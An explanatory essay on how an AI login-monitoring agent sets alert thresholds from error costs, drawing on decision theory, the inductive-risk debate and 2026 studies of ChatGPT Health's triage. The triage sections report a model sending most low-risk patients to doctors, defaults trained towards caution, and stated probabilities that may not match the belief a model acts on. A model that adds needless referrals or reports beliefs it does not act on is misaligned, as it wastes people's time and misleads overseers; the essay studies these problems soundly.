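| 100 | 0.0099 | 2.15 | 157 | 4.4 | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 1.00 | 1,586 | 8.4 | 0.5% | 84.1% |

At a cost ratio of 1, the agent almost never alerts and catches a takeover about once every 14 months. An agent that never alerted would do almost as well, and both would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it falls as the agent catches more of the takeovers the manager cares about.

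The low precision in the second row, where only about one alert in 37 is real, follows from the costs, not from a fault in the detector. A manager who would accept 100 false alarms to avoid one miss should want an alert about a login with a 1 per cent chance of being a takeover, and nearly all such alerts will be false. If she thinks 157 false alarms a month is unreasonable, either she has overstated the cost of a miss or she needs a better detector. If takeover scores averaged 4 instead of 2, the best threshold for the same cost ratio would give 50 false alarms and catch 9.2 takeovers.

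Converting the ratio into hours can help her choose it. If each false alarm takes two minutes, a ratio of 1,000 means that a missed takeover is as bad as losing about 33 hours of work. False alarms would take up 53 hours of her month, and by that ratio the takeovers the agent caught would still be worth more than the time lost. But the formula treats each login separately and counts the fifteen-hundredth alert the same as the first. In practice she would stop reading the alerts carefully long before then, and the ones she ignored would not prevent any harm.

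### Caps, budgets and worst cases

When the manager cannot put a figure on the costs of errors, she can instead cap the share of ordinary logins the agent may flag and have it catch as many takeovers as it can within that cap. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one that alerts on the highest likelihood ratios catches the most real events. In the login example the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so for a cap of 1 per cent the threshold is the score that 1 per cent of ordinary logins exceed.

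Radar engineers sometimes reverse this method, fixing the share of targets the system may miss and then minimising false alarms. A manager who insisted on catching nine takeovers in ten would need a much lower threshold.

She could also have the agent flag a fixed number of logins each day, say the five with the highest scores. This suits a person with a fixed amount of time. The table compares these choices, and its last column gives the cost ratio at which the formula would have produced the same threshold.

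| Rule | Score threshold | False alarms a month | Takeovers caught, of 10 | Equivalent cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of ordinary logins flagged | 2.33 | 100 | 3.7 | 70 |
| Average of five alerts a day | 2.18 | 146 | 4.3 | 94 |
| 90% of takeovers caught | 0.72 | 2,360 | 9.0 | 1,750 |

A manager who chooses a cap or a budget is still weighing the errors, though she may not realise it, and the weighting shifts when circumstances change. If takeovers became ten times rarer, a 1 per cent cap would still produce 100 false alarms a month, but the agent would catch only one takeover about every three months. The equivalent cost ratio would rise from 70 to about 700, even though the manager's view of the errors had not changed.

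A daily budget of five alerts has a different weakness, because the agent sends five however many attacks there are. On a quiet day it reports logins that barely stand out, and if an attacker gets into 40 accounts in one afternoon, it reports only five of them. The manager could avoid both problems by letting the agent send fewer alerts when nothing scores highly, and exceed five for logins whose estimated probability of being malicious is above some high threshold.

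If she knows the costs but has no idea of the base rate, she can use a third method, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule. For each possible flagging rule, the agent works out the expected cost for ordinary logins and for takeovers separately and takes the larger of the two. It then picks the flagging rule for which that larger cost is smallest. Jeffrey calls this extreme pessimism. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule gives the same result as the ordinary cost calculation at the least favourable base rate. For the login detector and a cost ratio of 100, the agent would behave as if about one login in six were a takeover and flag some 6,800 ordinary logins a month. Jeffrey accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but observes that nobody has explained when. For a login monitor, even a rough guess at the base rate would be more useful than the minimax rule.

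### Referring doubtful logins to a person

So far the agent has had two options. Suppose it can lock an account, stay quiet, or refer the login to someone at the company who will find out who logged in. A false lockout costs 20, a missed takeover 500 and a human check 4. Assume for now that the person always gets the right answer and that an intruder does no harm while waiting to be checked. The expected costs are

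stay quiet: 500p

lock: 20 × (1 − p)

refer: 4

Referring has a lower expected cost than staying quiet when 500 × p is more than 4, which means the agent's belief p is above 0.008. It has a lower expected cost than locking when 20 × (1 − p) is more than 4, which means p is below 0.8. The agent should therefore stay quiet below 0.008, lock above 0.8 and refer everything in between. In general, the lower limit is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a false lockout.

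Without the option to refer, the agent would lock the account at any belief above 20/520, or 0.038. At that belief, locking and staying quiet both have an expected cost of 19.2. At any other belief, one of them has a lower expected cost, so referring would never be worthwhile if a check cost more than 19.2. In general, referring can be worthwhile only if a check costs less than (c_FP × c_FN) / (c_FP + c_FN).

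With the login detector, the agent would refer about 205 ordinary logins and nearly 5 takeovers a month. It would lock an account during a real takeover about once in ten years, because scores high enough to raise its belief in a takeover above 0.8 are rare. The total expected cost of errors and checks would be about 3,430 a month, compared with 4,450 if the agent could only lock or stay quiet.

These limits depend on how accurate the person is. If she wrongly clears one takeover in ten, referring costs 4 + 50p, because each referred takeover now has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 500. The lower limit rises only from 0.008 to 0.009, but the upper limit drops from 0.8 to 0.23, because above that point the referral and her mistakes together cost more than the false lockouts she prevents. Language models also have their own tendencies to defer, which may not match any of these limits.

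### Waiting for more evidence

An agent often doesn't have to decide at the moment of login. The account goes on to open files, change settings or send messages, and each action is further evidence. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories, suits this situation. The agent keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios of everything it has seen in the session. It alerts if the product reaches an upper limit, dismisses the session if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next action.

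The limits come from the error rates the user will tolerate. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable share of misses, they are

upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the upper limit is 0.95/0.01 = 95 and the lower limit is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. A session ends in an alert only when its evidence is at least 95 times as likely to come from a takeover as from an ordinary login. So if 95 per cent of takeovers reach this limit, at most 1 per cent of ordinary logins can. Similar reasoning gives the lower limit. Both limits are slightly approximate, because the last piece of evidence can carry the total past them.

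Suppose every action gets an independent score with the same distributions as before. A login with a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of e^4, or about 55, so the agent waits. If the next action scores 1.5, its ratio is 2.7, the combined ratio rises to 148, and the agent alerts. If the next action scores −1 instead, its ratio is 0.018, the combined ratio returns to 1, and the agent keeps waiting.

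Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A test with a fixed number of actions would need four per session to achieve these error rates. Wald's approximation gives an average of 1.5 for ordinary sessions and 2.1 for takeovers, though the true averages are somewhat higher because of the overshoot. Over a month, the sequential test would produce about 100 false alarms and catch 9.5 takeovers. An agent that looked once and raised the same number of false alarms would catch 3.7. However, the sequential test takes longer to raise an alarm, and an intruder may be reading the payroll in the meantime.

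The upper limit of 95 is a likelihood ratio, not a percentage. With starting odds of 1 to 999, reaching it makes the agent only about 9 per cent sure. To base the limits on costs, the manager would also have to say how much each hour of waiting costs her.

When an agent repeatedly checks against a fixed threshold, the probability of a false alarm keeps growing, whereas Wald's sequential test limits it. Suppose the agent examines each account's latest activity every hour and alerts if the score is above 2.33, which happens by chance in 1 per cent of checks on an ordinary account. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21 per cent, after 24 independent checks, and 63 per cent after 100. It grows more slowly if successive checks share much of their evidence, but each check can still add to it. Wald's test keeps a running total across checks, and reassuring evidence lowers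 that total. For an ordinary session, the probability that the total ever reaches 95 is at most 1 in 95, however often the agent checks.

Statisticians have shown that a version of this test, applied to deaths among doctors' patients, could have helped to identify the British doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer well before anyone caught him. But the test needs a clear description of both possibilities, and its basic form assumes that the same one holds throughout. If an intruder takes over a session that an employee opened hours earlier, the employee's ordinary activity will count against an alert.

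### Whether to report a probability instead

All of these methods rely on someone's judgement of how bad each error is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the people who weigh the evidence can leave that judgement to others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, they must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

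Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner thought it applied to all of science, including the conventional significance levels in statistics, and he quoted a textbook statement that these levels had no rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question. He thought the danger lay in making such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

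An agent with no stated threshold weighs the errors in a similar way. If Rudner is right, telling it to be objective won't remove the need to judge how serious each error is.

Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must weigh how serious the errors would be, but concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for some decisions. If the scientist instead gives them both the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can apply a threshold that suits their decision.

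Jeffrey's reply suits an agent whose output has several uses. With the costs in the referral example, a 3 per cent belief in a takeover justifies asking a person to check but not locking the account. A single yes-or-no alert would force the same threshold on both decisions. *Classification vs. Prediction*, an essay on medical statistics, similarly recommends making any yes-or-no classification at the point of care, "when all utilities are known", and not in the data analysis.

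But nobody will read 10,000 probabilities a month. If the manager looks only at the highest 50, the fifty-first has the same effect as no alert, so she is still applying a threshold. Instead, the agent could record a probability for every login, and a short program could compare each one with a threshold calculated from the manager's costs of errors. She could then change the costs without changing the agent.

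Yamin and colleagues' results support this division of labour, at least for small models. They tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the belief stated in the same answer. Even with the same evidence, mentioning costs in the prompt shifted their beliefs by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 per cent in the three most coherent models, and further training reduced them more. Even so, it would be prudent to ask for the belief before mentioning any costs and to leave the comparison to code. The results don't show whether the beliefs were accurate, because the researchers compared each model only with its own earlier belief.

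### Objections to reporting probabilities

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about errors. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he ranked this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view would be hard to put into practice and doesn't resemble science as we know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation beside them. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his own proposal, though he didn't think they could save Rudner's.

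Later philosophers, notably Heather Douglas, restated Rudner's answer in terms of doubt about the estimate itself. Parker explains the reasoning in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Any estimate of uncertainty is itself somewhat uncertain, and someone who offers one implies that this further doubt is too small to matter. Whether it matters depends partly on how bad an inaccurate estimate would be. Parker does not fully endorse the argument. She cites one critic who thinks it confuses believing with acting, and another who points out that Jeffrey assumed people always have precise degrees of belief, which would leave no further doubt to judge. She also asks whether someone who has done their best to represent their uncertainty still has a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong.

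Doubt about the probability itself can determine whether a login monitor sends an alert. At a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is 0.99 per cent. The agent should therefore send an alert at a probability of 2 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent, yet it may have little basis for preferring one figure to the other. Parker argues that climate scientists face a similar problem and should often give coarser estimates, because they don't know enough to justify a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. Her example is the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 per cent.

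That scale would not help the manager, because "very unlikely" covers both 0.5 and 2 per cent, and she should hear about a login at 2 per cent but not one at 0.5. A numerical range would be more useful. If the agent reports a belief between 2 and 6 per cent, the whole range lies above her threshold and she doesn't need greater precision. If it reports 0.5 to 2 per cent, the range includes her threshold, so she knows the agent cannot determine which side of it the login falls on. Choosing the width of the range still involves a trade-off, since a wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. Hicks (2020), in *Comment*, describes a reply by Wright, Magnus and Hicks to Brian MacGillivray, who had rejected the argument from inductive risk in the case of risk assessment. They concede that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves unavoidable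 trade-offs.

Values may also influence an estimate before anyone reports it. Parker discusses Eric Winsberg's argument that climate probabilities depend on many past choices about how to build the models, and that social priorities influenced some of those choices in ways nobody can now undo. She replies that practical reasons, such as which computer code a team already had, may explain many of these choices, and that coarser estimates are less sensitive to them.

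A developer who trains a machine-learning detector can explicitly build the costs of errors into its probabilities by choosing how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. If missed takeovers carry 100 times the penalty of false alarms, a common training method will produce a detector whose estimated odds of a takeover are about 100 times too high. A login with a true probability of 1 per cent will then get an estimate of about 50 per cent. If the manager applies a threshold of 1 per cent to that estimate, she counts the cost of a miss twice and will receive far too many alerts. Before she uses the formula, she needs to know whether the detector's probabilities already include someone else's costs.

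Even if science should be free of social values, as some philosophers still argue, an agent that decides whether to lock an account or wake the manager at 2 a.m. needs a threshold that reflects the costs of errors. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that the possibility of error does not by itself force scientists to consult social values when they set standards of evidence. On their account, a significance threshold helps researchers decide whether an experiment has found a real difference, but accepting a scientific claim requires much more, including different methods that rule out other explanations. They add that disagreements about values are harder to settle than disagreements about evidence, so bringing values in would make consensus less likely. But they treat practical decisions separately from scientific ones, and the agent's decisions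 are practical.

An agent that only reports probabilities is closer to a scientific adviser. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but argues that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends a limited version of Jeffrey's ideal, arguing that it is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported figures.

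A login monitor could meet those conditions if the company had checked the monitor's probabilities against many past logins and a program applied the threshold. It would fail them if the agent produced its percentages without that check and the manager read "2 per cent" as "probably fine", when she should be alerted at 1 per cent, given what errors cost her. An agent also cannot leave the decision to others if it has authority to lock accounts at night and nobody is awake to read its report, so the manager has to give it the costs of errors before she goes home.

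## Measuring the threshold an agent uses when none is given

Before the office manager gives her agent a cost ratio, she can find out which one it already acts on without access to the model's internals. She can show the agent a set of old logins, ask how likely each one is to be a takeover, ask separately what it would do about each one, and compare the answers.

### The procedure

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, and call the result revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, adapted this method to language models. For the login monitor, it has five steps:

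1. In a new conversation, show the agent one login and ask for the probability that an outsider is using the account. Leave out alerts and the costs of errors, since either might influence the number.
2. In another new conversation, show the agent the same login with its usual instruction, and record whether it alerts.
3. Repeat both steps for a varied set of logins, and find the threshold that best reproduces the decisions.
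4. Convert the threshold t to a cost ratio, (1 − t) / t, which is the earlier threshold formula solved for c_FN / c_FP.
5. Count how many of the decisions the threshold explains.

The table shows invented answers for ten logins.

| Login | Probability of a takeover | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warehouse account, usual computer, working hours | 0.01 | Quiet |
| 2. Salesperson, usual laptop, late evening | 0.02 | Quiet |
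| 3. Director, usual phone, at an airport | 0.03 | Alert |
| 4. Bookkeeper, new phone, home city | 0.05 | Quiet |
| 5. Salesperson, new laptop, another city | 0.07 | Quiet |
| 6. Bookkeeper, usual laptop, hotel abroad at 2 a.m. | 0.12 | Alert |
| 7. Warehouse account, new device, after wrong passwords | 0.20 | Alert |
| 8. Director, new device, abroad, no trip on the calendar | 0.35 | Alert |
| 9. Bookkeeper, two distant cities within an hour | 0.60 | Alert |
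| 10. Former employee's account, unknown device | 0.90 | Alert |

Any threshold above 0.07 and no higher than 0.12 reproduces every decision of the ten except the alert about the director at the airport. The agent therefore acts as though a missed takeover were roughly 7 to 13 times as bad as a false alarm (7.3 times at a threshold of 0.12, 13.3 times at 0.07). To narrow the range, the manager would need more logins with probabilities between 0.07 and 0.12.

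With hundreds of cases, researchers usually fit a curve, which allows for some inconsistency in the decisions:

probability of an alert = 1 / (1 + e^−(p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP))

The expression in the outer brackets is the expected cost of staying quiet minus the expected cost of alerting. When the two are equal, the curve gives an alert a probability of one half, and the belief at that point is the implied threshold. The best fit to the ten logins puts c_FP at about 2.4 and c_FN at about 29.4, for a cost ratio of 12 and a threshold of 0.075. This curve gives the alert about the director a probability of 19 per cent. Only the ratio of the two costs is meaningful, because their size also depends on how erratic the decisions are.

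When alerts are rare, a threshold that explains a high share of the agent's decisions can mislead in the same way as high accuracy, because never alerting would also explain nearly all of them. The manager should therefore choose logins with a wide range of probabilities and check that the fitted threshold explains more decisions than always alerting or never alerting would. If the agent alerts on every login, the test shows only that its threshold is below the lowest probability in the set.

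The ratio also depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. An agent with an implied threshold of 0.10 appears to use a ratio of 9. But if only 1 per cent of the logins it rates at 0.10 are takeovers, alerting the manager to those logins is justified only at a ratio of at least 99.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known case of a language model with an unstated threshold is ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it sent people with emergencies to hospital (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the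 patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the scenario included a remark that might bias the judgement of urgency.

For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Three doctors set the accepted answers. They accepted only D in two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood of someone with diabetes. Each scenario had two versions with 16 variants each, so these two scenarios accounted for 64 messages.

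ChatGPT Health caught 31 of the 64 emergencies, or 48 per cent. It missed 28 of the 32 asthma messages but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. Those five all included test results, and it missed none that described only symptoms. In its explanations for the five, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis, then cited the patient's steady readings as reassuring.

The chatbot did much better on textbook emergencies. In a later test with 128 messages about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it recommended the emergency department every time. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that it had trouble with complicated scenarios where it had to judge how long a patient could wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

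ChatGPT Health made the opposite error at the other end of the scale, telling 65 per cent of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. A four-level scale has three thresholds, so a system can have a high threshold for sending people to hospital and a low one for sending them to a doctor's surgery.

### Defaults in other models

Khurram Yamin, Christopher Kelly, Bryan Wilder and Eric Horvitz reused these cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026) to find out whether ChatGPT Health had failed to recognise emergencies or had recognised them but applied too high a threshold. They reduced the four levels to the question of whether the patient needed emergency care immediately.

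Their main set has 576 cases: the 64 emergencies and 512 cases in which D was not an acceptable answer. Like the original study, it leaves out 384 borderline cases in which the doctors accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health sent about 10 per cent of the 512 to the emergency department. Judging by the counts in the original supplement, nearly all of those it sent there could reasonably have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

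The researchers also used a wider set of 1,248 cases. It restores the borderline cases and adds 128 cases about textbook emergencies and 160 about suicidal thoughts, all from the original study's follow-up tests. Any case in which the doctors accepted D counts as an emergency in this set, giving 640 emergencies and 608 others.

The study tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, for 18 configurations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. GPT-5-mini mattered most because Ramaswamy and colleagues had recorded it as the model behind ChatGPT Health. In one conversation, each model gave the probability that emergency care was needed, and in another it answered yes or no to going immediately.

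The table compares ChatGPT Health's results on the 576 cases with those the study highlights for the other model families, which ran with high reasoning and no stated priority.

| System | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | about 10% |
| Other model families shown | 94–100% | 12–28% |

All the models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked the cases well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99. On the wider set, where many emergencies were borderline, the models with high reasoning had AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.94. The researchers therefore attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient needed) to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals.

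The researchers measured the defaults on all 1,248 cases by comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities, so the results don't depend on where the doctors set the cutoff. The defaults were moderately to strongly weighted towards avoiding missed emergencies, and they varied with both the model and the reasoning level. A hospital that switched models or changed the reasoning setting could therefore change its threshold without knowing it. In most configurations, and with most of the priorities the researchers tried, a single threshold explained 80 to 100 per cent of the decisions.

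Even GPT-5-mini's default threshold favoured safety, yet ChatGPT Health, which was reportedly built on that model, missed half the emergencies. This may be because the two results measure different things. An implied threshold describes how a model's decisions relate to its own probabilities, whereas recall is the share of emergencies, as judged by doctors, that it catches. A model with a threshold of 10 per cent can still miss a real emergency if it gives that emergency a probability of 5 per cent. ChatGPT Health also had different answers to choose from.

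### How far the threshold explains the misses

ChatGPT Health's result lies below GPT-5-mini's ROC curve, so applying a threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities, however high, could not have produced it. At the same false-alarm rate, those probabilities would have caught more than 48 per cent of the emergencies. The gap is much smaller on the wider set of cases. The researchers suggest that the product may not have followed one consistent set of priorities.

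They could not test this directly because OpenAI no longer offers the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined and has not disclosed the product's system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed with the product's published decisions more often than any other configuration. This supports using it for comparison but doesn't show that it is the same system.

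The main result also depends on very few medical situations. The 64 emergencies are variants of four descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. If ChatGPT Health had sent every asthma patient to hospital and changed nothing else, it would have caught 59 of the 64, or 92 per cent. One of the original study's peer reviewers objected that the variations had little effect on the answers, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests. In the published review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients.

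A doctor working with Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the asthma cases and disagreed that D was the only defensible answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, the team ran the original 60 descriptions, without the other variants, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a version in a patient's own style, and had the models answer with a letter or in prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers to letters. The last column covers only the four emergency descriptions.

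| Wording | Answer | Accepted answers, all 60 | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy but greatly changed the measured rate of missed emergencies. In the patient-style prose condition, every answer counted as a miss had been scored as a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. When the same message required a letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs.

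An answer that depends on what the patient finds out next has no single threshold. A login monitor might give the same kind of answer by recommending that an account be locked unless the bookkeeper confirms the login within an hour. Recording that as either an alert or silence would distort the measurement. In the six-model test, about 60 per cent of the patient-style prose answers made going to hospital conditional on information the model didn't have.

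In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that format, not capability, drove the failures in the original study, but they have since narrowed this claim. Each format produced a new answer, so they cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also did not test ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the four unmodified emergency descriptions in the original data. That result is a fairer comparison for their table than the 52 per cent across all variants.

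The July study changes the format again by asking a yes-or-no question. This removes the option of seeing a doctor within two days, which ChatGPT Health typically chose when it missed an emergency. The change in available answers may therefore explain some of the difference between ChatGPT Health's 48 per cent and the other models' 94 to 100 per cent.

OpenAI also objected to how Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The original prompt required the system to choose even if it would normally have asked for more information. This is a reasonable objection to treating 52 per cent as the rate in everyday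 use, but it doesn't show that the everyday rate is low.

### Where a default might come from

The best evidence is about the effect of the prompt. Besides the effect of the answer format, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in borderline cases ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3 per cent of messages with a biasing remark and 3.3 per cent of those without. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues also tried telling models to reason like a front-line clinician and to judge seriousness separately from urgency. This gave the two highest accuracies in their paper, 90.0 and 88.3 per cent, but they ran each configuration only once.

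Explanations based on training are more speculative. A peer reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study suggested that training data contain few cases at the extremes of urgency, which could pull answers towards the middle of the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation but could not check it because they did not have access to the training data. It would account for both the missed emergencies and the needless appointments, but it fits less well with the perfect result on textbook emergencies, unless those are common in medical writing.

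Training for accuracy could also produce a default threshold. If a developer rewards correct answers and penalises both kinds of error equally, the best policy is the one for a cost ratio of 1. This explanation is conjecture, and it cannot be complete, because the July study found that defaults favoured avoiding missed emergencies.

Developers may instead have trained caution into their models, for instance by rewarding advice to see a professional when in doubt. This would lower the threshold for emergency referrals, but it might also make "see a doctor within 48 hours" the preferred answer to almost any medical question. To test either idea, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and measure each one's threshold. The triage studies compare finished products, which differ in many ways besides their rewards.

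### Whether the stated probability is the real belief

The procedure assumes that the probability an agent states is the one it acts on. If it isn't, the cost ratio will be wrong. Suppose an agent starts flagging logins at a stated probability of 0.05, which implies a ratio of 19. If the agent is actually acting on a probability of 0.30 for those logins, the ratio is only 2.3. An observer can't tell from the decisions alone which ratio is correct.

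Yamin, Tang and colleagues examined this with GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or the cause of an infant's crying, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The fitted costs explained 61 to 82 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model. In some settings, the models almost always deferred, which left little variation for estimating the costs.

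Random error in the stated probabilities had little effect on the estimates. When the researchers added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the median cost ratios changed by no more than 2.5 per cent. Averaging five separate answers for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2 per cent. Neither check would detect a consistent error, such as a model always reporting half the probability it acted on.

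A more demanding check tests whether the agent's stated probability includes all the relevant information that its decisions reveal. Suppose an agent gives 50 logins the same probability of 0.10 but flags only 20 of them. If the flagged logins turn out to be takeovers more often than the others, the agent must have used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues report that, in earlier work, questions about probability that didn't mention costs did well on consistency tests of this kind, and better than questions that specified the costs.

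Models decide differently when the decision prompt includes the probability. When the researchers added a model's own estimate to the prompt, the share of decisions explained by the fitted costs rose to between 85 and 100 per cent, but the costs themselves also changed, and the models became less willing to defer. The same happened when the prompt supplied the correct probability. The researchers had predicted how much the correct probability would improve each model's decisions if its costs stayed the same, and their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

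So if the manager measures her agent's threshold using two separate conversations, the result applies to an agent that decides without first writing down a probability. If her working system records a probability before each decision, she should keep that step in the decision prompt when she measures.

Other evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can contain information about an emergency without that information having much influence on its answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Using activity from when a model processed the case description, the classifiers distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model had to answer with a letter or in prose. Just before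 the model chose a letter, the signal was weaker, and the features the researchers had identified as medical were inactive.

This fits the idea that some errors arise when a model turns its assessment into an answer. However, a classifier's success shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it makes a decision or states a probability. The study also covers only 60 descriptions, and its models are much smaller than those in most of the other triage tests.

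Researchers also need to ask the agent for the probability of an emergency, because its confidence in its answer cannot serve as the belief in step one. "80 per cent confident in C" does not give that probability. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores also averaged 79.3 per cent when its letter was correct and 76.1 per cent when it was wrong. After Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for some descriptions being harder than others, the score no longer predicted accuracy.

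### Stating a cost ratio to the model

If a default threshold is unsuitable, the simplest remedy is to state the costs of each error. The July study tried this with seven cost ratios. A missed emergency was 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral in three of them, an unnecessary referral was worse by the same factors in another three, and the two errors were equally bad in the last. A ratio of 10:1 here means that a missed emergency is ten times as bad. The prompt gave both costs and asked the model to minimise the expected cost. The researchers then estimated the ratio each model had actually used, again by comparing its decisions with the probabilities it had stated separately.

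GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at extremes such as 1:10 and 100:1. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted with reasoning off, and still acted as though missed emergencies were much worse even when told the opposite.

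Stating the threshold itself, such as 0.09 for a ratio of 10:1, produced similar results. With ratios of 5:1 and 10:1, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies on the main set without adding false alarms. On the wider set, it caught roughly 30 per cent more, with slightly more false alarms. Lowering the threshold along a fixed ROC curve normally adds false alarms as it catches more emergencies, so a gain with no extra false alarms suggests that the stated ratios also made the model's decisions more consistent with its ranking of the cases.

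### Setting the threshold outside the model

The study's other remedy applies the costs outside the model. A hospital collects a modest number of local cases that its doctors have reviewed, chooses a cost ratio, and tries different thresholds on the model's stated probabilities to find the one with the lowest total cost of errors. A program then applies that threshold to later cases, or the hospital can convert it back to a cost ratio and state that ratio in the prompt.

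This method can work even though most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model's probabilities are all several times too high, the fitted threshold will be higher to match. The stated probability also doesn't have to be the belief behind the model's own decisions, because the model no longer makes the decisions. But its probabilities must rank cases well, and their relation to real outcomes must stay the same.

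The July study shows how the best thresholds would have performed on the same cases used to select them, so they would probably perform somewhat worse on new cases. The variants add to this problem because a threshold that suits 16 nearly identical asthma patients may not suit a different patient with asthma.

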